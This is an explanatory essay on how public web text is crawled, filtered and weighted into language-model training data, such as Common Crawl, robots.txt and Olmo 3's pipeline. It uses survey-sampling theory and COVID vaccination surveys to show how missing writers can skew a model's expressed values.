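# Whose voices remain in public web text, and how that shapes the values of pretrained language models

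## How public web text becomes a model's training data

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from text that people wrote for other purposes, most of it from public web sources such as news articles, company pages, blogs, and forum threads. The writers are not a cross-section of any population, because they are people who chose to write in public, on sites that allow web crawlers, and whose pages passed several rounds of filtering. Explaining the opinions that language models express therefore requires asking who wrote the training text, who is missing from it, and how much their absence matters.

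A childminder might write on a parents' forum that every family should get three free days of childcare a week. The forum's server would then store her post and make it available at a public web address.

### From the forum to the archive

Some weeks later the address may be requested by a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically and follows their links to further pages. Search engines and AI companies run their own crawlers, but much of the text used to train language models comes through Common Crawl, a US non-profit that copies web pages and gives the copies away. Its crawler is called CCBot. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a two-week crawl that collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (named web servers). About 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the crawler. Common Crawl releases a new archive roughly every month,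 and counted 2.16 billion pages in the one for October 2026.

Even an archive this large holds only part of the web. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the dataset as "a sample of the web" and explain that CCBot generally keeps a randomly selected subset of a site's pages. CCBot can select only from pages it has found through links from other sites or through a sitemap, a list of addresses that the site publishes. It also returns less and less often to pages that rarely change. This saves effort for new material but, as Common Crawl (2026) concedes, makes it hard to judge how completely the archive covers any one site. So nobody can simply look up the chance that a given forum thread was archived.

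### The robots.txt file

Before it fetches anything else, a well-behaved crawler reads a small text file at the top level of the site, at an address such as www.example.com/robots.txt. Martijn Koster devised the convention in 1994, and Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, wrote it up as a proposed internet standard in 2022. Three lines are enough to refuse two crawlers:

```
User-agent: CCBot
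User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The "User-agent" lines name the crawlers, here Common Crawl's and one of OpenAI's. The "Disallow" line gives the start of the addresses they should not fetch. Every address on a site begins with a slash, so a slash alone covers the whole site, while "/members/" would cover only that section. If two rules match the same address, the longer one applies. An asterisk in place of a name covers every crawler the file doesn't name separately. If a site has no robots.txt file, every crawler may fetch whatever it finds there.

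Obeying a site's robots.txt file is voluntary. Koster and colleagues write that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". Common Crawl says its crawler, CCBot, follows them. The evidence on AI crawlers in general is mixed. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025, *Is Misinformation More Open?*) review one earlier study that found the major ones largely compliant and another that found only moderate compliance, with some of the violations coming from programs that used a false name. Site owners who want more than a request can set their server to block any visitor that identifies itself as a particular crawler. They can also send a legal demand, and Common Crawl lists the ones it receives in a public registry. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that by May 2025 nearly 60 percent of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler.

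The format has fields for crawlers and addresses but not for authors, so the childminder cannot use it herself. The forum's owner decides for all members, regardless of their preferences. A new rule also applies only to future visits. If CCBot copied her thread last year, lines the owner adds today do not affect that copy.

### From the archive to the training mix

Raw archives are poor training material because they contain spam, menus, error messages and many copies of the same page. Every developer cleans them differently, and most developers of leading models do not publish what they kept. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, is an exception. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data for each stage of training and the code that prepared it. They built their web corpus, the large collection of filtered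 web text on which the model trains, from 104 Common Crawl archives that run to the end of 2024.

| Step | What drops out | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection from 104 archives | | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based and language filters | Spam and adult sites, very short or long pages, repetitive or symbol-heavy text, everything not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
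| Near-duplicate removal | Copies that differ in details such as a header | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | Boilerplate within pages | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by topic and quality | Mainly pages with low quality scores | 3.15 billion |

About one captured document in eighty reaches the model, but this ratio overstates the loss of voices because much of the reduction comes from removing duplicates. CCBot may have captured the childminder's thread in a dozen different archives, and removing eleven of those copies would still leave one. The language filter does exclude people. It would have removed her post if she had written it in Polish, however good it was. For someone who writes in English and gets past the rule-based filters, the last two figures in the table are the informative ones. They show that roughly a third of the 9.7 billion deduplicated documents contributed to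 training.

Much of that last cut depends on a statistical estimate of quality. Ettinger and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts documents by their resemblance to labelled examples. The good examples came from ELI5, a set of questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and from three collections of instructions to and conversations with AI assistants. The bad examples were ordinary web pages. "Quality" here means likeness to a helpful explanation. The classifier contains no rule about opinions, but it probably scores a patient account of how childcare subsidies work higher than an angry post from someone who wants a subsidy.

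The developers then sorted the pages into 24 topics, divided each topic into 20 quality tiers, and set how often the model would see each tier, if at all. In one example they give, the model never sees the lowest 40 percent of pages and sees the top 5 percent seven times.

To set the balance among topics, Ettinger and colleagues trained many very small models on different mixtures of text and measured how well each predicted the text of test problems in mathematics, programming and question answering. They then fitted a regression to predict the score of any mixture and chose the one with the best predicted score, subject to limits on repetition. The chosen mixture has a far larger share of science, mathematics and software text than the web does. None of the tests measured whose views the text contains, so any change in the balance of opinion is an unmeasured side effect.

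The finished mixture, Dolma 3 Mix, contains 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Web pages make up 76.1 percent of it, academic PDFs 13.6 percent, and program code 6.9 percent. Wikipedia, though well known as a source for AI, makes up 0.04 percent.

### From text to a base model

Pretraining consists of one exercise, repeated trillions of times. Given the beginning of a document, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the training program compares these probabilities with the token that the author actually wrote. The penalty for a document is

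$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. If the model gave the true token a high probability, the penalty is small. After each batch of text the training program shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers $L$.

This rule connects the makeup of a corpus to the opinions in a model's output, because the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. Suppose "Free childcare would" opens a sentence in a hundred documents, and seventy go on to praise the idea while thirty attack it. With no other cues, the best prediction gives praise a probability of 0.7. Without half of the favourable documents, that probability would fall to 35 in 65, or about 0.54. Real models use cues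 from all the preceding text rather than counting exact phrases, so after two paragraphs in the style of a taxpayers' lobby they will predict an attack. The corpus matters most when the prompt gives few such cues.

A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not trained further. It continues text, so if someone types a question, it may well produce more questions, as if continuing a web page of questions. Olmo 3 Base doesn't quite fit this definition, because its developers give it that name only after two shorter stages that follow the main one. The first, midtraining, uses the same prediction task on 100 billion tokens from a second mixture, Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix. The second trains the model to handle long documents.

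Only 22.5 percent of Dolmino comes from general Common Crawl pages. Much of the rest is text that other models wrote or rewrote. For 5.9 percent of the tokens, Ettinger and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to turn posts and comments from academically relevant Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions. These questions may preserve what a poster knew, but they preserve little of how the poster argued. Roughly another 14 percent is written-out reasoning and instructions with answers, which prepare the model for its later role as an assistant. Researchers who treat a recent base model as a plain reflection of the web need to account for this material.

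### Post-training

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant by training it further on demonstrations, preferences or rewards. It takes much less computation than building the base model, which accounted for over 90 percent of the computation for Olmo 3. The assistant version, Olmo 3 Instruct, went through three post-training steps.

Post-training began with supervised finetuning, in which the model practised next-token prediction on about 2.15 million prompts with suitable answers. Direct preference optimisation then used some 260,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers and training reinforced those that scored well. A checking program scored answers in mathematics and code, and a second language model scored open-ended conversation.

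These steps add opinions that seldom come from people. Ettinger and colleagues took many of the demonstrations from other companies' models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In many of the preference pairs, the answer from a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family is automatically treated as better than the answer from a tiny one. The developers also made at least one openly political choice when they discarded reasoning examples that reflected "Chinese political values". Post-training can therefore mask the tendencies a model learned from the web, or leave them in place on subjects its examples do not cover.

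### What a model's "values" are

In this research, a model's values are its measured dispositions, meaning stable tendencies to favour certain opinions, principles or choices across many prompts. The term does not imply that the model believes anything or has inner experience. A single answer is weak evidence of a disposition, because the same model may agree with a statement in one wording and reject it in another.

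In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured models' political views using 239 policy statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. One statement is the childminder's view that childcare should be free for all parents on at least three days a week. Each statement comes in six versions, including a negation and a reversal of its meaning. The researchers combined every version with twelve instructions and sampled thirty answers to each combination, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. They averaged the answers within each policy area, such as the welfare state, into a score from −1 (consistent opposition) to 1 (consistent support).

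The negated versions matter because some models tend to agree with whatever a prompt contains, and this scoring cancels out such agreement. A score near zero is harder to interpret because it can come from a model that responds inconsistently to every statement or from one that firmly supports half the statements in a policy area and firmly opposes the others.

### Four points at which a voice can be lost

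The childminder's opinion can fail to reach the model in four ways, each with a different person making the decision.

1. **It was never written in public.** She tells a neighbour, or writes in a private chat group. No crawler can reach her words and no archive holds a trace of them, so only surveys of people can reveal who is absent for this reason.
2. **It was deleted.** She removes the post, a moderator does, or the company behind the forum shuts it down. Timing is decisive, because a copy that CCBot made beforehand remains available to developers who use older archives.
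3. **The site refused.** The forum's owner disallows crawlers. Other parents can still read the thread, and anyone can read the robots.txt file, which makes refusals unusually easy to count.
4. **A filter removed it.** The crawler fetched the page, but a developer's rules on language or quality threw it out. Outsiders can compare the rejected pages with the accepted ones only if the developer publishes both, or describes the filters well enough for someone else to run them again.

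## Web text as a survey with missing respondents

These losses would not matter if web corpora were large enough to hold everything. Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, quotes an anonymous reviewer of the paper who argued that training sets "are not a sample at all, they are the entire data universe". On that view, nobody is missing, and if a model leans one way on childcare, it is because people lean that way too.

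Rogers, a computational linguist, replied that this would hold only if the data universe were all human speech and writing. Nobody can collect that, and she hopes nobody ever will. "Anything less than that is a sample", she writes. The sample is also skewed, because people differ in their access to technology and in their power to protect their privacy and copyright, and because much of what they write is on closed platforms such as Facebook. Developers who still train on Common Crawl need an argument that these distortions are harmless or that the benefits outweigh them.

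A web corpus is therefore a sample, and survey statisticians have long studied how badly a sample can mislead when people are missing from it. Making the sample larger does little to prevent this.

### The chance of entering the sample

A pollster starts from a target population, the people the sample should represent, such as all adults in a country. The pollster then draws the sample from a sampling frame, a list of addresses or telephone numbers that stands in for that population. People who are not on the list form a coverage gap and have no chance of entering the sample. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019), a framework for errors in research with online data, cites the standard textbook point that coverage error "exists before the sample is drawn". Nonresponse comes later, when people who could have been in the sample are missing because they, or someone acting for them, refused.

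The childminder falls into the coverage gap if she shares her views only with her neighbour. If she posts her view and then deletes it, or the forum's owner blocks Common Crawl's CCBot, her absence is nonresponse. Quality filters also reduce her chances of being included. They have no close counterpart in polling, because pollsters don't discard answers for being badly worded.

A person's response propensity is the probability that their text ends up in the sample. For web text, it is the product of the chances of getting through each of the four points of loss, so modest disadvantages compound quickly. If a group's members have an 85 percent chance at each point, their propensity is about 0.52, and at 75 percent it falls to about 0.32.

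### When absence becomes bias

Let $Y_i$ be 1 if person $i$ agrees with some claim and 0 otherwise, and let $p_i$ be that person's response propensity. The true level of agreement is the plain average $E[Y]$ over the population. In the sample each person counts in proportion to $p_i$, so the expected level of agreement there is, to a close approximation in large samples, $E[pY]/E[p]$. Subtracting the truth gives the bias:

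$$\frac{E[pY]}{E[p]} - E[Y] \;=\; \frac{E[pY]-E[p]\,E[Y]}{E[p]} \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,Y)}{\bar{p}}$$

The numerator is the covariance between propensity and opinion, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. The denominator is the average propensity. If people who agree are as likely to be in the sample as people who disagree, the covariance is zero and so is the bias, however few people respond. *Against All Odds*, an article on falling response rates, traces this condition to 1988 work by the statistician Jelke Bethlehem.

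Suppose a population has two groups that differ on whether childcare should be free three days a week. Group A makes up 60 percent of the population, and 30 percent of its members agree that it should. Group B makes up the other 40 percent, and 70 percent of its members agree. The true level of agreement is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 70 = 46 percent.

If people in A now have a propensity of 0.5 and people in B one of 0.3, and everyone who gets into the corpus contributes the same amount of text, group A supplies 0.30 units of text and group B 0.12. Of these 0.42 units, 0.174 support the claim, so the corpus shows 41.4 percent agreement, which is already nearly five points too low.

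Then the platform used by most of group B closes, and B's propensity falls to 0.1. The corpus shrinks by 19 percent, which a developer with trillions of tokens might hardly notice. Agreement in the corpus drops to 34.7 percent, more than eleven points below the truth. The covariance has doubled in size, from −0.0192 to −0.0384, while the average propensity has fallen from 0.42 to 0.34.

Other changes to the same population show how loosely the amount of lost text is tied to the error.

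| Change | Propensity of A | Propensity of B | Text left | Agreement in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.3 | 100% | 41.4% |
| B's platform closes | 0.5 | 0.1 | 81% | 34.7% |
| Both groups write half as much | 0.25 | 0.15 | 50% | 41.4% |
| A withdraws to B's level | 0.3 | 0.3 | 71% | 46.0% |

Halving the whole corpus changes nothing, and losing 29 percent of it in the right place removes the bias entirely.

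Real surveys behave somewhat like this. In a 2008 meta-analysis, Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva compared nonresponse rates with measured bias across many surveys. *Against All Odds* recounts that their work and an earlier analysis by Groves found the rate to be a poor guide to the average level of bias. However, a 2018 meta-analysis by Carina Cornesse and Michael Bosnjak, covering 69 papers, did link higher response rates to lower bias. There is some reason to expect a link, because the missing share limits the error. If 5 percent of people are missing, a percentage calculated from the sample can be off by at most five points, but if 60 percent are missing, it can be off by as much as 60 points. A count of the sites that block AI crawlers therefore indicates, at best, how large the bias could be. Estimating the actual bias requires some knowledge of how the missing writers differ from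 those who remain.

### What size can and cannot buy

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, turned the covariance formula into an exact statement about any single dataset. He replaced the propensity $p_i$ with a record of what actually happened: $R_i$ is 1 if person $i$ is in the data and 0 if not. The average of $R$ is $f$, the fraction of the population included, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so dividing by $f$ gives

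$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N \;=\; \rho_{R,Y} \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_Y$$

The left side is the error, the sample average minus the population average. On the right, $\rho_{R,Y}$ is the correlation between being included and holding the opinion, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. The middle factor depends only on the share of the population in the data. The last factor, $\sigma_Y$, is the standard deviation of the opinion, which for a yes-or-no question is greatest when people split evenly. The identity holds however people came to be included, provided the recorded answers are true.

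The reviewer's argument holds when $f$ equals 1, because the middle factor is then zero and so is the error. A corpus that really were the entire data universe would have no bias. For anything less, size helps much less than one might expect. A dataset that covers 80 percent of a population with a data defect correlation of 0.05 has the same expected squared error as a simple random sample of about 1,600 people.

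Random sampling works well because it keeps the correlation tiny, typically around $1/\sqrt{N}$ in a population of $N$ people, or about 0.00007 for the roughly 230 million eligible voters in the United States. Self-selection doesn't guarantee this. Meng examined a large survey from the 2016 presidential election and estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for intending to vote for Donald Trump, meaning that his supporters were very slightly less likely to report their choice. With that correlation, responses from 1 percent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, estimate his support only as accurately as a random sample of about 400.

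The same conversion works for the two-group example, where the correlation is about −0.08 at the start and −0.16 after the platform closes. On the childcare question, the corpus is as informative as a random sample of about 119 people before the closure and 19 after it. Those numbers stay the same whether the population is a million or a billion. A developer who sees billions of documents may feel very sure of a figure that is no more reliable than one from a small random sample.

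### Two huge surveys of vaccination

Most errors of this kind go undetected because nobody knows the true answer. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception, since the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) used that count to check three online surveys of adults.

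Facebook and the Delphi research group ran a survey that collected about 250,000 responses a week through Facebook's news feed. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey reached about 75,000 people per round by email and text message. A third survey, by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos, questioned only about 1,000 people at a time. By May 2021, the Facebook survey overstated the share of adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points and the Census survey by 14. The Axios-Ipsos survey was off by about 4 points, and its margin of error contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people, even though its size gave it a very small stated margin of error.

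Weighting, which counts respondents from underrepresented groups more heavily, did not remove the large surveys' errors. The Facebook survey weighted by age and gender but not by education, and people with no more than a high-school education made up 21 percent of its weighted sample, compared with 39 percent of adults. That explains some of the error. But the Census survey weighted by education and race and still overstated vaccination by more than ten points. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of the Axios–Ipsos data using only age and gender, as Facebook had, the estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for Facebook.

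Most of the difference evidently came from recruitment. Ipsos recruits its panel from a list of postal addresses and gives a tablet and internet access to people who have neither, a group missing from a web corpus. In one round, only 21 respondents came from this group, but dropping them raised both the estimate and its error by half a point.

The errors also grew over the months. Bradley and colleagues point out that the correlation between an outcome and responding to a survey can rise even if each person's likelihood of responding stays the same, because the outcome itself changes. At first, eligibility rules largely determined who was vaccinated. Later, vaccination depended more on personal choice, and the people who chose it may also have been the people who answer surveys. Similarly, a web corpus could become less representative on an issue, even with exactly the same people writing,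 if the opinions of those who write and those who don't began to diverge.

Later work found similar problems elsewhere. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys in India. The one with a median of 25,000 respondents was off by 37 points on average, and the one with a median of 2,700 was off by 14. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 surveys and found that 29 missed the vaccination rate by more than chance would explain, and 24 of those overestimated it. Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues looked at three more small or medium-sized American surveys, and two of them missed the official figure as well.

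*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, accepts that big surveys don't solve every problem but objects to judging a survey by one number. The data defect correlation does not account for sources of error other than biased sampling, and a survey that gets levels wrong may still be useful for other purposes. This criticism of the method is fair. Bradley and colleagues compute their correlation from the total error, so it also includes effects of question wording, and the three surveys worded the vaccination question differently. But wording is unlikely to explain most of a 17-point error.

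### Three kinds of missingness

Whether weighting can repair a sample depends on what the respondents' absence is related to. Statisticians distinguish three cases, following Donald Rubin's 1976 work.

Text is missing completely at random if everyone is equally likely to be absent. This would happen if a disk failure destroyed a random tenth of an archive. The corpus would be smaller, but its balance of opinion would stay the same apart from chance variation.

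Text is missing at random given recorded traits if people's chance of being missing depends on their group but not on their opinions within that group. Despite the name, the absence can be very uneven. The two-group example fits this case because members of B are missing more often than members of A, but within B, people who want free childcare are exactly as likely to be missing as people who don't. A researcher who has a record of which texts come from B and knows B's true share of the population can weight the texts to recover the 46 percent.

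When text is missing not at random, absence depends on the opinion itself, even among people who are alike in every recorded trait. Suppose that after the platform closes, the members of B who agree with the claim have a propensity of 0.07 and those who disagree have 0.17. The group's average is still 0.1 and the corpus is as large as before, but only 49 percent of B's remaining text supports free childcare, although 70 percent of B's members do. Even a developer who weighted B's text up to its proper 40 percent share would estimate 37.6 percent agreement instead of 46, and could not detect the error from the remaining text.

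*Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (Simmons and Hare, 2023) describes nonresponse bias as especially pernicious when it follows a relevant trait that nobody can observe, such as a tendency to vote Republican. Neither of the large vaccination surveys recorded which party people supported, which may be one reason weighting fell short.

Missing people are harder to correct for in web text than in either survey. A pollster usually knows a respondent's age, sex, education and region, whereas a developer typically knows a page's address, its language and the date of the crawl. Which of the three labels applies depends on what someone has recorded. If people's absence depends only on their age, for example, a pollster could correct for it by weighting, but a developer who has no ages could not.

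### From the corpus to the model's answer

A language model's predictions depend on who seems to be writing, so its output doesn't reflect the average opinion in its training text. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and a third believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes, without identifying the author.

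Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles and then used it to generate new ones. About 31 percent of the results fitted the first kind of author, 33 percent the second, and the remaining 36 percent only the author who believes everything. These shares matched those of the contributors to the training data. A simple statistical test could also identify the kind of author from the network's internal state halfway through an article, with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set that internal state to the average for the first kind of author, 89 percent of the output matched that author's beliefs.

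The encyclopedia is a simplified example, since real authors do not write lists of propositions. Product reviews are closer to ordinary text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network still came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and fixing that unit at a high or low value made the model write praise or complaints.

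In this picture a base model has learned a mixture over kinds of author, and the prompt shifts the weight among them. For authors of kind $k$,

$$P(\text{next}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_k P(k\mid\text{prompt})\;P(\text{next}\mid k,\text{prompt}), \qquad P(k\mid\text{prompt})\;\propto\; w_k\,P(\text{prompt}\mid k)$$

$w_k$ is the mixture proportion, the share of the corpus that expresses group $k$'s opinions. The right-hand expression is Bayes' rule, which weights the group's share of the text by how likely that group would be to write the prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) uses the same reasoning to explain how models pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt. Its proofs assume a model that fits its training distribution perfectly, which no real model does.

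In the two-group example, group B's share of the text falls from 29 to 12 percent when B's platform closes. The table gives the probability that such a model continues a prompt about childcare with agreement.

| What the prompt contains | Before the closure | After the closure |
|---|---|---|
| No clue to the writer | 41.4% | 34.7% |
| A phrase five times as common in B's writing as in A's | 56.7% | 46.0% |
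| A passage 200 times as likely to come from B as from A | 69.5% | 68.6% |

When a prompt all but names the speaker, losing some of B's text barely changes the answer, because the model still has enough of it to learn from. Without a clue, the model relies on each group's share of the corpus, and the answer moves by nearly seven points. With a faint clue, it moves by almost eleven points, because the hint is no longer enough to shift the answer towards B. Gaps in the corpus therefore most affect users who don't describe themselves or who reveal their background only through a turn of phrase.

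This calculation assumes that the model imitates B as well as it did before, with a third of the material, but in practice it may do worse. *SoK* (2023), a review of what language models memorise, describes a result by Wolf and colleagues, who treat a model as a mixture of distributions and show that, under certain technical conditions, a long enough prompt can bring out any component of the mixture. A group that lies wholly in the coverage gap has no such component, so a prompt can bring out at most what other people have written about it.

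Assistants are a more complicated case because post-training fixes who is speaking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate the many characters in its text, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Their evidence includes Claude writing "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when it explains why humans crave sugar. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is broadly right, an assistant's answers do have an identified speaker, but one that developers assembled from the characters available in the corpus.

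### Where the comparison strains

Ipsos can say what share of the people it approached took part because it began with a list, but the web has no list of authors. Sen and colleagues note that in research on a single platform, the platform serves as the sampling frame, and researchers can sometimes collect every account on it. That gives a complete count of the platform's users but doesn't show how they compare with other people.

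Available lists of websites can omit the sites whose absence a researcher wants to measure, as if a pollster estimated the refusal rate by interviewing people who had agreed to an interview. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, could check for this because Slovakia's domain registry, unusually, publishes all 493,505 of its registered domains. Of 10,000 drawn at random, only 2,254 appeared in Common Crawl's recent records. Sites that block Common Crawl's crawler drop out of those records, so a list built from them missed about a third of the Slovak sites that opt out of AI training.

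A corpus is measured in tokens rather than people, so people who write more have more weight than they would in a poll. If one person in a hundred writes a hundred times as much as each of the others, that person supplies about half the text. The bias formula still holds if $p_i$ becomes the expected number of tokens that person $i$ contributes, but the covariance can then be much larger, because the amount people write varies far more than a probability can. Developers' choices also affect how much weight each writer has. When Ettinger and colleagues show a model the top pages on a topic seven times, they multiply those writers' tokens by seven. Some text, such as a company's product page, doesn't represent any individual's views. Sen and colleagues warn that accounts run by organisations or automated programs can also be mistaken for people.

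Unlike survey respondents, people who write on the web haven't been asked a question. Sen and colleagues point out that this has an advantage, because people who don't know a researcher is watching have less reason to give the answer that looks good. But someone who writes about football every day may hold firm views on childcare and never mention them. A person's response propensity on the web therefore varies by topic, and it probably rises with how strongly they feel about the topic.

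People who decline a survey usually withhold only their own opinions, whereas a site owner who refuses crawlers usually does so for everyone who writes on the site. This is a proxy refusal. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit of 14,000 web domains, describes web administrators as often imperfect stand-ins for the writers. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) adds that few hosting companies let their customers edit robots.txt. Its data also include large publishers that lifted their restrictions after selling access to AI companies, so a proxy can also consent on the writers' behalf.

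Sometimes the web platform, rather than the site owner, sets the opt-out signal. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent" and finds that the platform's default determines the signal in most cases. Opt-outs that are on by default appear on 60 to 95 percent of a vendor's sites, while those that owners have to switch on appear on at most 2.1 percent. Few of these signals can reflect a considered choice by the author of a page.

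Proxy refusal applies to everyone on a site regardless of their opinions, so it can bias the balance of opinion only through differences between the sites that refuse and the sites that don't. If a vendor's default removes thousands of online shops, the balance of opinion on childcare will hardly change. But if a community argues about politics on one large forum and that forum refuses, most of the community's side of the argument could be lost, including posts by members who would gladly have contributed.

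The hardest problem is that nobody has agreed on a target population. The designers of a national poll define its target as the nation's adults. A model might reasonably represent the adults of the country that built it, everyone who uses it, all speakers of a language, or humanity, and the same corpus is biased differently relative to each. Rogers gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on articles that Reddit users had shared. That corpus is a fine sample of what Reddit users read and share, but not of the general public. Grieve et al. (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, ask corpus builders to define the variety of language they want to represent, including its internal dialects, before they collect anything. Developers of general-purpose models rarely start from such a definition.

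A representative sample may also be the wrong standard. Rogers observes that developers may want a system to be less racist than the text it learned from, and that people's everyday questions, mostly about time and weather, would make poor training data for a system that answers questions. Few patients would want medical advice based on popular opinion. The case for a representative sample is stronger on questions of values, such as the childcare question, because expertise cannot settle how much a society should spend on childcare. But treating the population's average as the correct answer is a choice about what a model is for, and the bias formula only measures distance from a target someone has already chosen.

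## Who writes the public web and whom the filters remove

If the target population is humanity, about a quarter of it is missing before crawling begins. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion do not. Those 2 billion are the simplest part of the coverage gap, since they have no web text to block from crawlers or filter out.

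### People who are offline

A country's income makes more difference than a person's sex or age, or whether they live in a town.

| Group | Share using the internet |
|---|---|
| High-income countries, 2026 | 93% |
| Low-income countries, 2026 | 32% |
| Urban residents, 2026 | 82% |
| Rural residents, 2026 | 63% |
| Men, 2026 | 79% |
| Women, 2026 | 74% |
| People aged 15 to 24, 2026 | 86% |
| All other ages, 2026 | 74% |
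| Europe, the Americas and the Commonwealth of Independent States, 2025 | 88–93% |
| Asia-Pacific, 2025 | 77% |
| Arab States, 2025 | 70% |
| Africa, 2025 | 36% |

The regional figures come from ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025) and are less reliable than the others, because ITU has since revised its estimates for that year. The 2025 edition put internet use in low-income countries at 23 percent. A rise to 32 percent in one year is probably due more to the revision than to new users.

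A percentage measured only among internet users can differ from the figure for the whole population by no more than the share of people who are offline. That limit is 7 points in high-income countries and 68 points in low-income ones. The gap between men and women in internet use causes less distortion at this stage. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, women would make up about 48 percent of internet users at the 2026 rates, and about 44 percent at Africa's 2025 rates, when women there were 0.78 times as likely as men to be online.

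Mobile broadband networks cover 92 percent of Africa's population, but only 28 percent use mobile internet on a device of their own. These figures come from a 2026 index by the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, summarised in Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa*. Building more phone masts will not close this gap, which is partly due to expensive handsets.

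### People who write where crawlers can read

Someone who uses a phone only to message relatives and watch videos is an internet user but writes nothing a crawler can collect. The same is true of parents who argue about childcare only in WhatsApp or private Facebook groups.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) describes who publishes on the web. The researchers searched 24 Common Crawl archives from 2020 to 2023 and found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. They used one program to sort the sites into organisations and individuals, a second to extract the roles that people claimed for themselves (as in "I am a designer, entrepreneur, and mother"), and a third to look for place names.

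Three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Of the 2.6 million that belonged to individuals, about 2 million named at least one role, and 1.1 million of those named one in the arts, design, entertainment, sport or media. Many people with their own websites have work to show or sell. Most of the sites the program could locate were in the United States or the United Kingdom, with India third. The childminder would not appear in this dataset, because she posts on someone else's site.

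Reddit users matter more than most forum users because developers have relied on them to select other people's text. GPT-2 was trained on pages they linked to, and Olmo 3's quality classifier was trained partly on examples from Reddit. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites survey figures from 2016 in which 71 percent of Reddit users were male, 59 percent were aged 18 to 29, 43 percent called themselves liberal and 19 percent called themselves conservative. The site's users have probably changed since then, but the selections that developers made in the 2010s reflect the users of that time.

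Wikipedia supplies little of Olmo 3's training text, but it has had a similar influence because several developers have used it as their example of good writing. Gururangan and colleagues review research showing that men outnumber women among its editors despite Wikimedia's efforts to change this, that few editors live in rural areas, and that a small number of people write most of the content. Of the ten people mentioned most often in English Wikipedia, seven are US presidents and only one, Queen Victoria, is a woman.

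### A few sites supply most of the text

Gururangan and colleagues examined OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and found that 1 percent of its about 311,000 web domains supply 75 percent of the documents. The average domain in that top 1 percent therefore contributes roughly 300 times as many documents as the average domain in the rest.

Survey statisticians have a way to express such imbalance. If source $i$ supplies a share $s_i$ of the text, and each source counts as a single voice, the sample is about as precise as one with

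$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

equally weighted sources. This is the effective sample size. The BBC and the *Guardian* supply 1.5 percent of OpenWebText each, the *Washington Post* 1.2 percent, and the *New York Times* and Reuters 1.1 percent each. With the next five sites added, the squared shares already sum to about 0.0012, so the effective number of sites cannot exceed 840, however many small blogs make up the remainder. A newspaper is not really a single voice, since it employs many writers and prints letters from people who disagree with them. But its writers share an employer and a style guide, and they are not a cross-section of the public either. In 2018, members of racial minorities made up 37 percent of the US population and 17 percent of newsroom staff.

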